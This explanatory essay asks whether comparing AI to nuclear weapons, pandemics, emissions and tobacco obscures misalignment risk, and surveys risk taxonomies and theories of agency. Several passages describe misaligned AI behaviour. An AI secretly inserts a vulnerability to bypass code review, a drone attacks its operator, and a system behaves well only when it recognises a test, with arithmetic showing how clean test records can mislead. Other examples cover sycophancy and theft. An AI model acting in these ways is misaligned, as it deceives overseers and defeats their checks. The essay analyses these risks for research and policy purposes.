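# Does comparing AI to bombs, pathogens, emissions and cigarettes hide the risk of misalignment?

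## The comparisons and the argument against them

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to dangers their audience already knows, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and smoking. Scientists, company executives, journalists and campaigners all make these comparisons. Some want to convey how bad the harm could be, and others want to recommend a remedy already tried against the older danger, such as a treaty or a lawsuit.

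The comparisons have critics, including some who agree that advanced AI is dangerous. They object that a bomb, a virus, a ton of carbon dioxide or a cigarette has no goals, whereas one of the main worries about AI is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers and users did not want it to have. Someone who hears that AI is like the bomb may picture a weapon in the wrong hands, or one that goes off by mistake, but not a system that resists being switched off. The comparison would then convey that AI is dangerous while hiding one of the main reasons.

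### Who compares AI to what

The best-known example is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. It calls for the prevention of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", like work against other dangers to whole societies, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some signatories come from fields that deal with the risks AI is being compared to, among them Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, and the climate scientist Alan Robock.

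The sentence is about priority. It puts AI in a class of very large risks but doesn't explain how extinction would come about. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. In the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before anyone had built an atomic bomb, and for as much international effort as states have put into preventing nuclear war. He also argued that institutions for AI should exist before an emergency, because the public paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19.

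Pathogens came into the campaign in a second way. Hendrycks emailed reporters a list of ways AI could cause large-scale harm, and Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, noted that it included people using AI to create bioweapons. A pandemic was therefore both a comparison for the risk and something AI might help someone cause, and a reader could easily confuse the two.

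Comparisons with the bomb have multiplied since. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized the sale of advanced AI chips to China. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he told an interviewer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The same day, Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) summarized the executives' message as AI being "one more piece of firepower" in the contest between the United States and China. That summary fits Amodei's remark, which concerned who gets hold of the technology, but it leaves out his worry about AI itself. In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he expected AI both to "go wrong on its own" and to be misused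 by criminals and hostile states.

In the late summer of 2026, writers disagreed about comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The historian Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reported from Silicon Valley that experts there expected superintelligence soon and feared it. Kluth (2026), in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recommended Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons as a guide to the AI threat. Eight days later, Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

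Climate change is usually listed alongside AI as another threat. Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, grouped AI with bioengineering and climate change in a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*). He was contrasting people who warn of these dangers with conspiracy theorists. He argued that the dangers come from diffuse forces that no individual controls, so people should look for allies rather than villains. In this case, AI resembles emissions in having no culprit.

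The main purpose of comparing AI to tobacco is to blame the companies that sell it. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, described a wave of litigation in which Florida had sued OpenAI, the chatbot company Character.AI had settled, and courts had refused to extend to chatbots Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The cognitive scientist Guest (2026) argued in *We've been here before!* that AI companies, like earlier industries, are knowingly misleading the public to sell a product. Guest and her colleagues also object to using verbs such as "learn" and "reason" for machines, which they describe as "humanising them while dehumanising us", according to Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a blogger's survey of recent research. For critics like these, a comparison is useful if it keeps attention on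 the company and off the machine.

### How an analogy works

An analogy explains one thing, the target, by comparing it to a more familiar thing, the source. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who studied metaphors in everyday speech, gave a standard example in which people talk about arguments in the language of war, as when they attack a position or defend a claim. War is the source and argument is the target.

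In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure-mapping, a theory of what people carry over when they compare one thing to another, as when they describe an argument as a war. They drop most attributes of the objects themselves, such as soldiers' uniforms, and keep the relations between the objects: one side attacks, the attack forces the other to defend itself or give ground, and a side that gives too much ground loses. Gentner added that people prefer relations connected in a system, especially a causal one, to isolated relations, so attack, retreat and defeat carry over together.

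In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the features of an analogy's source by whether the target shares them. When argument is compared to war, the positive analogy consists of the features they share, such as opposed sides and the possibility of defeat. The negative analogy consists of the features they do not share, such as killing. The neutral analogy consists of features whose status is still open, such as whether one side's gain must be the other's loss, as it mostly is in war. A person with only the metaphor to go on will probably assume that it must, although people often learn from arguments they lose.

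AI researchers who mention the bomb put its lack of goals in the negative analogy, among the features they know AI doesn't share, and think no more about it. A listener who knows little about AI doesn't know whether AI also lacks goals, and so by default assumes it is like the bomb, where somebody built the weapon, somebody ordered the strike, and a city burned. On Gentner's account, people carry over causal chains like this one most readily.

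Some comparisons avoid this objection. "AI could be as deadly as nuclear war" compares only how deadly the two are, so a listener can accept it without assuming they are alike in other ways. The 2023 statement is closer to this kind of comparison than to a full analogy. Hendrycks's remark about scientists before the atomic bomb draws more parallels, since it also brings in the inventors, their foresight and the negotiations that should follow.

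### What metaphors do in policy

People compare AI to many more things than these four. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, 2023) collects 55 comparisons and groups them by what they describe: what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (a weapon, a substitute for labour) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a "black swan").

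Maas listed the issues that each comparison brings to a policymaker's attention. The issues for AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons are geopolitical effects, races between states and proliferation. Those for AI as a weapon in civilian life include traceability and terrorism, and those for AI as an environmental pollutant include the energy that training consumes. None of these entries covers the system's own goals. Those come up under "optimisation process", with the risk that a system optimises for the wrong target, and under "agent", with the difficulty of getting a delegate to act in the interest of the person who delegated. This fits the critics' complaint well, but the list is one scholar's reading of what each metaphor emphasises, and Maas did not measure what audiences infer from the metaphors.

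Maas found that metaphors affect a technology at five stages. During invention, the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors committed to electric cars after General Motors cancelled its early model. During research, the likeness between software code and legal text drew lawyers into studying code. Metaphors then affect which problems reach the political agenda. Campaigners won support for bans on blinding lasers and landmines by emphasising the injuries they cause, but the same approach has done less against "killer robots". Metaphors also affect which remedies seem natural, as when comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms influenced the early debate on nanotechnology. Finally, they affect legislatures and courts. Whether a judge likens a chatbot to a search engine or treats it as a creator of content may affect whether its maker receives the protection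 of Section 230.

The influence of metaphors has limits. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which participants read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most people in both groups chose law enforcement, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which gave more weight to public-health-style measures. Maas also declines to call any metaphor wrong, since each suits some purposes better than others. He warns that a metaphor used carelessly may miss a key trait of the technology or suggest traits it does not have.

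### Harari's objection

Harari argues that the bomb comparison misses AI's power to decide. In the 2023 interview with Fridman, he called AI the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself. An atom bomb, he said, "cannot decide which city to bomb". Taylor (2023) reports in *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat* that he repeated the point that September at a festival in London, reminding the audience that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. He instead compared AI to an alien species arriving from California rather than outer space.

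By January 2026 Harari had stopped calling AI a tool. In his Davos talk, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that a person can choose to use a knife to cut salad or to murder someone, but that AI is "a knife that can decide by itself" which of the two to do. He then told the story of Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won his battles, liked the country and took it over.

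Harari makes another objection to the nuclear comparison in an essay on his book *Nexus*. He argues that nuclear technology had one major threat that everyone could imagine, while AI has hundreds that are hard to imagine, from new kinds of financial crisis to religious cults led by an AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he attributes the number of threats to the release of millions of non-human agents that make decisions and have ideas of their own.

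Harari does not keep strictly to his own rule. He has grouped AI with climate change and, in GZERO Media's *Yuval Noah Harari*, called one possible result of the technology "a social weapon of mass destruction". His notion of deciding is also broad. The decisions he listed for Fridman include whether a bank gives someone a mortgage, but a program that turns down an applicant exactly as the bank wishes has no unwanted goals. The argument about misalignment therefore needs the narrower claim that a system may make decisions to pursue goals nobody gave it.

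### The argument in five premises

Put together, the critics' case against hazard comparisons, meaning comparisons of AI to bombs, pathogens, emissions or cigarettes, goes as follows.

1. In the source cases the harmful thing has no goals, and harm comes through people who use, release, emit or sell it.
2. Misalignment is harm from an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not want it to have.
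3. Audiences who hear a hazard comparison carry over the causal story of the source as well as its severity.
4. They therefore take the risk from AI to be misuse, in which somebody intends the harm and uses AI to bring it about, or accident, in which nobody intends it.
5. They then back remedies for misuse and accident, and these remedies leave misalignment out.

The conclusion is that hazard comparisons can persuade people that AI is dangerous and still leave them unprepared for one of the main dangers.

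According to the first two premises, there is a mismatch between AI and the things it is compared to. Whether they are true depends on definitions and on hard cases such as a natural pandemic, which nobody has to release. The other three premises are about how audiences respond to the comparison. A critic could be right about both bombs and AI, and the comparison would still be harmless if listeners took from it only the size of the danger. The argument therefore depends most on the third premise, and if it is false, the fourth and fifth fail too.

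News coverage offers anecdotes for both sides. Bloomberg's "firepower" fits the third premise, but so would any accurate summary of what Amodei had said about chips. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel*, a Norwegian news item from shortly before the UN General Assembly's 2026 session, supports the other side. Its headline has Bengio likening AI to nuclear weapons, and his first quoted words below it are that companies have a reason for warning that "we are losing control". Surveys and experiments would have to show whether readers who saw the comparison also took in the warning. Research on metaphor has so far given little help. Making Science Public found no academic analysis of the metaphors in talk about AI safety, and surprisingly little on those that liken AI's problems to pollution.

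## Misuse, accident, misalignment and structural risk

According to the critics' fourth premise, people who hear AI compared to a bomb think the danger is misuse or accident. AI researchers have used "accident" to mean any harm that nobody intended, which includes misalignment, and also to mean a breakdown, such as a brake failing, which does not. In the first sense, a listener who expects an accident is not wrong.

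Three questions help tell the possible disasters apart. Did any person want the harm? Did the system pursue something its developers and users did not want? Could one careful actor have prevented it?

In misuse, a person wants the harm and the system does what that person wants, as when a hacker gets a model to attack a power grid. In an accident, nobody wants the harm and the system has no unwanted goal, but it malfunctions or lacks information, like a self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian. In misalignment, the people involved may not want harm either, but the system causes it while pursuing an unwanted goal. Structural risk comes from incentives and competition, so one careful actor cannot remove the danger while others keep taking the same risks. A disaster with structural causes can also be a misuse, an accident or a case of misalignment.

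### From two kinds of risk to four

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine-learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. Under this definition, misalignment was a kind of accident. The paper described superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives as an extreme scenario that dominated public discussion of accidents, but it focused on practical problems with existing methods.

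Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into misuse and accident. Misuse meant using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, for example by faking a video to disrupt politics. Accidents were harms from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, and the typical example was a self-driving car that misinterprets its surroundings and crashes.

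Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They gave the First World War as an example. On one prominent but still debated interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to the war because their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it helped states find each other's hidden missiles and submarines, a government that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

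Incentives also affect how people build AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' vehicles. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think more capable engineers might have helped but would have faced the same pressure.

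Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for structural risk by asking what would happen if one person behaved differently. Someone worried about misuse would change a malicious individual's motives or access to the technology, and someone worried about accidents would make an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. From the structural perspective, either change would often leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

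*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post by Sam Clarke with Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate category. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident but also had structural causes. So it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how much a particular risk would fall if incentives improved.

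In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), with Dafoe among the co-authors. The paper divides the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches highly skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It groups them by the defences each calls for, and so by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the adversary is a user who instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI, which knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake involves no adversary, as when an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and systems,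 and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented them. Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of the paper called mistakes "accidents", a term that had previously included misalignment but here did not.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a broad sense that doesn't require a system to be able to put what it knows into words. The test is whether the reason for the harm is intrinsic (in the system or its training) or extrinsic (in its surroundings). An AI that jokes about death to a user at a funeral, when nobody has told it about the funeral, has made a mistake. An AI that praises an argument because the user likes it is misaligned, since it may have learned in training that agreement earns approval.

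By this definition, even a loan-assessment program biased against minorities counts as misaligned, although it has no long-term goal. The critics of hazard comparisons have a narrower case in mind, which Shah and colleagues call deceptive alignment and are most concerned about. In this case, a system pursues a long-term goal, knows that people do not want it to, and deliberately takes power from them to achieve it. In their example, programmers reward an AI for each code change that goes live, and it learns the goal of getting changes live instead of writing good code. Once the programmers trust it and check it less, it secretly inserts a vulnerability that lets it publish code without review.

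### The dispute over "accident"

Two years before the DeepMind paper, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) criticized the older division in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. ("X-risk" is existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) Krueger expected that, unless governments regulated AI, companies would release it recklessly, as they would any technology that can do great harm to outsiders. He argued that calling the resulting catastrophe an accident would excuse the companies, because the word makes an obvious risk sound unforeseeable. "Misuse" would be no better, because it suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world. Almost nobody wants that, Krueger argued, but many people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He considered most existential risk from AI to be structural, "like climate change", so he thought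 one of the comparisons that critics object to was a good description of how the disaster would happen.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wanted to keep some way of distinguishing an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. He thought newcomers often miss this difference. Rob Bensinger agreed that the terms might not be ideal but found the concepts natural, since developers either intended the bad outcome or did not. Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that they sought the outcome or only that they could have predicted it. In his view, a known side effect is not an accident.

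Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, disagreed about what the word "accident" conveys. He argued that people do blame a company when its product fails, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. "Structural" seemed more forgiving to him, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point about rhetoric, but still worried that blaming developers would lead people to think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

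Byrnes added the example of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979. President Carter's commission on the disaster had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Usage in safety research supports Byrnes, since an accident there is simply an undesired outcome. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) distinguishes that outcome from the conditions that can lead to it. But another commenter, Olivier Coutu, pointed out that people who work on road safety are abandoning "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault.

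Surveys about injuries partly support both Byrnes's and Krueger's views of the word "accident". Girasek (1999), in *How members of the public interpret the word accident*, reported on a telephone survey of 943 American adults. They most strongly took the word to mean that nobody had caused the event on purpose, which is how Byrnes uses it. Many injury experts feared that the public also heard other meanings in it, but Girasek found them right only about unpredictability, the connotation Krueger complained of. However, *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word "Accident"?*, a later review by Girasek, covered eleven studies from seven countries in which 56 to 89 per cent of respondents thought the events could have been prevented, even though the questions called them accidents. People can apparently find an accident hard to predict and still think it could have been prevented.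 None of these studies asked about AI.

A commenter on Clarke's post suggested replacing the pair of words with a scale from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee. Krueger's careless company would fall in the middle. The scale works well for deciding how much to blame the company, but it covers only people's states of mind. Of two equally negligent companies, one could release a system that crashes and the other a system that deceives its overseers.

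### Why misalignment fits neither word

Misalignment differs from misuse because it can cause harm that nobody wants. It is an accident only in Byrnes and Bensinger's sense of an outcome that people did not intend. In everyday speech, "accident" also suggests that something broke. For example, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes accident risk as coming from "some glitch, fault, or oversight". A developer who overlooks an unwanted goal has committed an oversight, but the system with that goal may be working very well.

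A story that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 shows the difference. In the story, a drone assigned to destroy missile sites attacked its own operator after the operator kept it from striking some of them. The Air Force said the next day that this was a thought experiment and no such simulation had taken place. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) retells the story as an example of "technical failure". But the imagined drone attacked its operator because that helped it achieve its objective of destroying missile sites.

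*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates intent, meaning whether a person intended the harm, from competence, meaning whether the model succeeded at something people did not want or failed at something they did want. The drone's behaviour and a self-driving car's failure to detect a pedestrian are both unintended, but only the drone's behaviour is competent.

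Mistakes and misalignment need different remedies. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so Shah and colleagues see more capable systems as a major part of preventing them. A more capable drone with the same objective would only be better at getting past its operator. Testing is also less reliable for a misaligned system than for a faulty brake, because a deceptively aligned system can behave well while people are evaluating it and pursue its own goal later. Shah and colleagues therefore borrow from computer security and propose treating the AI as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring its actions.

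Some recent classifications include this kind of harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as harm that humans or AI cause without realising it, as when a missing hyphen in its code led to the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft, and it lists misalignment separately. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from published sources, records whether a human or an AI caused each harm and whether it did so intentionally. One of the four possible combinations is harm that an AI causes on purpose, which the older division into misuse and accident leaves out.

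### Hard cases

The table applies the three questions to some difficult cases. The last column shows whether a nuclear bomb or a nuclear reactor would be a good illustration.

| Case | Did a person want the harm? | Did the system pursue something unwanted? | Could one careful actor have prevented it? | Kind of risk | Bomb or reactor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for money and the AI steals it | No | Yes | Probably the developer | Misalignment | Neither |
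| A would-be dictator runs an AI that does not obey | Yes, but a different harm | Yes | Probably the developer | Misalignment | Neither |
| An AI follows a harmful order perfectly | Yes | No | Often, by denying access | Misuse | Bomb |
| Rival firms skip tests and a system breaks down | No | No | No | Structural and accident | Reactor |
| Rival firms skip tests and release a system with unwanted goals | No | Yes | No | Structural and misalignment | Only for the skipped tests |

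The theft is a borderline case because the user did ask for money. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) treats similar cases as excessive obedience, in which an AI grants a request literally, like a genie in a fairy tale. An AI told to maximise profits, for example, might decide to eliminate regulatory oversight. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want, and this user did not want a theft. The bank would see the same missing money in every case, but the classification depends on what the AI believed and what the user intended. If the AI wrongly believed that the account belonged to the user, it made a mistake. If the user hoped it would steal and kept the request vague on purpose, that was misuse.

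Bensinger classed this case as an accident, although it looks like misuse because the dictator wants harm and causes it. Bensinger argued that the dictator's plans do not matter if the dictator is completely unable to carry them out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly argue that catastrophic misuse depends on a sufficiently aligned AGI, since nobody can set up a dictatorship with an AGI that will not act on their goals. Making the dictator's AI obedient would prevent this disaster but make a successful dictatorship possible.

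An AI that follows a harmful order perfectly is the clearest case of misuse, but DeepMind's definition covers only users who act against the developer's intent. It excludes the case where the head of an AI company orders its system to seize power, because there the developer wants the harm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four risk areas are not exhaustive. Defining misuse as harm that any person intends and uses AI to cause would include this case.

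The case of the rival firms resembles Kilian's example of a company that releases a misaligned model without thorough testing because of economic or geopolitical competition. A firm that stopped to test would fall behind its rivals. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) is more pessimistic and argues that firms can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure, without negligence or malice. Competition and drift explain how a dangerous system gets released, but not whether it then breaks down or pursues a goal of its own.

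A bomb is a good analogy for the obedient AI, because someone orders the destruction and the weapon carries it out. A reactor is a good analogy for the system that breaks down, because a plant operator under commercial pressure may also cut corners on safety, as the firms did. Neither analogy fits the dictator's disobedient AI. A bomb may fail to explode, or explode too early, but it will not choose its own target. Someone who compares this AI to a bomb will fear that the dictator gets what he wants, when in this case he loses control along with everyone else.

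## Hazards, tools and agents, and where AI systems fall

Unlike a bomb, the would-be dictator's disobedient AI chooses its own target. The critics' first two premises depend on this difference and assume that we can tell which things have goals. Ordinary speech doesn't help us tell, since people say that a river wants to reach the sea.

### Three definitions

A hazard, such as a storm or asbestos in a ceiling, can cause harm but has no goals and does not choose its behaviour in response to what people do about it. A tool, such as a hammer, does harm or good depending on its user's purpose. An agent chooses actions to reach its goals and adjusts those actions when circumstances change, including when somebody tries to stop it. For example, a burglar who finds the front door locked and tries the windows is an agent.

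These categories overlap. A loaded rifle is a tool when a hunter carries it and a hazard when it sits in a cupboard that a child can open. "Tool" describes how a thing relates to its user, and "agent" describes how it arrives at its actions, so one thing can be both. Showing that AI is a tool therefore doesn't rule out that it is also an agent, though people on both sides of the argument often write as if it did.

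Having a goal is harder to define. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a chess player trying to predict a computer opponent's next move. The player could take what Dennett called the physical stance and trace the electricity through the circuits, which would work in principle but be hopelessly laborious. The player could instead take the design stance, following the program's instructions and assuming that the machine runs as designed. People do this when they expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin, but by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The remaining option is the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine has certain information and goals, such as checkmate, and working out its most rational move. Dennett called anything whose behaviour people can predict this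 way an intentional system.

Dennett thought it was pointless to ask whether the chess computer really has beliefs and desires, because a player who speaks of its "information store" and "goal specifications" will make the same predictions. Predicting a machine's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it also works whatever the machine is made of and whether or not it is conscious. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes another passage in which Dennett says that some computers are intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious.

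One worry about attributing goals from the intentional stance is that everything will qualify as having them. Dennett (1981) raised this worry in *True Believers*, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. One could correctly predict that the lectern will not move by crediting it with a belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to stay there. Dennett excluded the lectern because everyone already knew that it would stay put, so the beliefs and desires added no predictive power. Lightning is a less clear case. An electrician once told him that lightning wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a worse one, and this was useful advice for protecting a water pump. Dennett concluded that goals come in degrees, and that a system has them in the full sense when its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional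 stance. Anyone may choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether its predictions succeed is a matter of fact.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, wrote their definition with AI in mind. They compared seven definitions from computer science and arrived at systems capable of "complex and impactful goal-directed action across multiple domains, with limited external control". They grade such systems on four properties:

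- autonomy, which runs from a system that can act only as its principal (the person it acts for) dictates to one that performs every task without oversight;
- efficacy, which depends on how much the system can change and on whether it acts in a simulation, through people or directly on the physical world;
- goal complexity, which runs from no goal at all to a system that generates goals of its own and interprets vague instructions;
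- generality, which is the range of domains it can work in.

On this account, an agent must have a goal but doesn't need a mind like a person's. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a robot that finds its way around a room and does complicated things there without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

Neither account requires consciousness, so a critic of hazard comparisons can say that an AI system has goals without saying that it feels anything. Neither account implies that agents are dangerous, either. A chess program pursues exactly the goal its programmers gave it, and people don't worry about it. Misalignment requires both agency and a goal that nobody wanted the system to have.

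### A storm and an attacker

Describing a danger as a hazard or as an agent changes how we calculate the benefit of protection. Suppose one disaster is coming, sites A and B would each lose 100 if it struck there, and a single guard can fully protect one of them.

If the disaster is a storm that hits A 80 per cent of the time and B the other 20 per cent, the guard should stand at A. The loss is then zero if the storm hits A and 100 if it hits B, for an average of 20. Guarding B would give an average loss of 80. The planner can announce the decision publicly, since doing so won't change where the storm goes.

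Now suppose the disaster is an attacker who has struck A in 80 per cent of past attacks. The same calculation again gives an expected loss of 20. But an attacker who sees the guard at A will strike B, and the loss will be 100. If the guard moves to B, the attacker will strike A. The record of past attacks was accurate, but those attacks happened before the attacker had faced a guard.

The planner can do better by choosing the guard's site at random and keeping it hidden. If the guard stands at A with probability *p* and the attacker strikes A with probability *q*, the expected loss is 100 × [*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*]. When *p* is one half, the expected loss is 50 whatever the attacker does. When *p* is anything else, an attacker who guesses the planner's habits can do more damage. For example, if the planner follows the old record and guards A 80 per cent of the time, the attacker can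 strike B for an expected loss of 80. The attacker has the same reason to choose each site with equal probability, and when both sides do so the expected loss is 50. That is much less than 100 but still two and a half times the loss from the storm.

Secrecy is therefore worth 50 against the attacker and nothing against the storm. So a practical way to tell an agent from a hazard is to ask whether it would matter if the other side found out about the precautions.

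In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a related criticism of a formula that American officials used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. The formula multiplies threat (how likely an attack is) by vulnerability (how likely it is to succeed) and consequence (how much harm it would do). In the example, this gives 0.8 × 1 × 100 = 80 for site A and 0.2 × 1 × 100 = 20 for site B. Guarding A reduces its vulnerability to zero but raises the threat to B from 0.2 to 1. With fixed inputs, the formula misses that rise and gives a total risk of 20. Cox objected that the factors are correlated, and that analysts should model how intelligent opponents pursue their goals with the information they have instead of assigning probabilities directly to their actions. He recommended calculations in which the defender moves first and the attacker then responds.

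The calculation for an attacker also applies to a terrorist with a bomb, although a bomb has no goals. Governments have planned against clever enemies with nuclear weapons for decades, and someone who compares AI to the bomb may well be thinking of such enemies. In that comparison, the clever party is always a person. If the AI system itself responds to defenses, then disarming or deterring the people involved does not reduce the problem to planning for a storm, which doesn't respond to them.

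### What a clean test record shows

Agents also change what people can learn from testing. Suppose engineers test a system 1,000 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate were 0.3 per cent, the chance of 1,000 clean tests in a row would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or just under 5 per cent, and at any higher rate it would be lower still. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A shortcut for finding this limit is to divide three by the number of tests.

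This reasoning assumes that the system behaves in use as it does in tests. That assumption can also fail for a car's brakes, since brakes that work in a warm laboratory may fail on an icy road. But engineers can cool the laboratory, and brakes do not perform better just because an inspector is present.

Suppose instead that the system recognises a share *r* of its tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at a rate *q* everywhere else, including in real use. The failure rate during testing is then (1 − *r*) × *q*, and the 1,000 clean tests put an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on that rate. The rate in real use could be as high as 0.3 per cent divided by (1 − *r*). If the system recognises nine tests in ten, the limit is 3 per cent, and if it recognises 99 in 100, the limit is 30 per cent. If it recognises 997 in 1,000, the clean record is compatible with failure practically every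 time in real use. Running more tests helps only if some of them go unrecognised.

A product can recognise a test without being an agent. Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only then. The cars had no goals, and the people who wrote and approved the software were responsible for the deceit. Independent researchers exposed it by measuring exhaust on the open road, where the software did not detect a test. The concern about the kind of deceptively aligned AI that Shah and colleagues describe is that it could behave well only during tests without any engineer having planned it, and could also notice when researchers were checking it in ordinary use.

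### Hard cases

Most things are harder to classify than a storm, which is clearly a hazard, or a burglar, who is clearly an agent. Asking who adapts when people take precautions makes them easier to classify.

A thermostat turns the boiler on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Read literally, it selects actions to reach a goal and changes them with circumstances, so it is an agent. Dennett accepted this but called it about the most degenerate case that could hold anyone's attention. He thought it could be credited with half a dozen beliefs at most, and that even those are hardly about heat, because the same device connected to other equipment would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Bennett's reply, *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, explains what an animal has that a thermostat lacks. An animal seeks food in many ways, triggered by different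 sensory inputs. Describing these behaviours as food-seeking shows what they have in common, which a physiological description is unlikely to do. A thermostat has a single mechanism for reaching its temperature, which cannot correct for a bag of ice on the sensor, and a description of that mechanism leaves nothing out.

Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The bag of ice would not fool this device for long. There is no single step at which it turns into an agent, so any sharp line would be arbitrary.

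A heat-seeking missile adapts during its short flight by turning when the aircraft turns, but a pilot can divert it with flares. Later missiles ignore many flares, but only because engineers redesigned the seeker, and a person still chooses the target. The missile is a tool with a small amount of agency. The air force that bought it corresponds to the opponent who notices the guard in the two-site example.

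The designer of a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can adapt it in advance to people's defenses. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a worm that checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris expected administrators to protect their machines by making them answer yes, so he had the worm install itself one time in seven regardless. Copies piled up and machines across the early internet slowed to a halt. The worm had begun as Morris's tool but was now a hazard he couldn't call back. Once administrators closed the handful of security holes it used, it could not find new ones. An AI agent that searched for new holes when the old ones closed would be taking over part of Morris's work.

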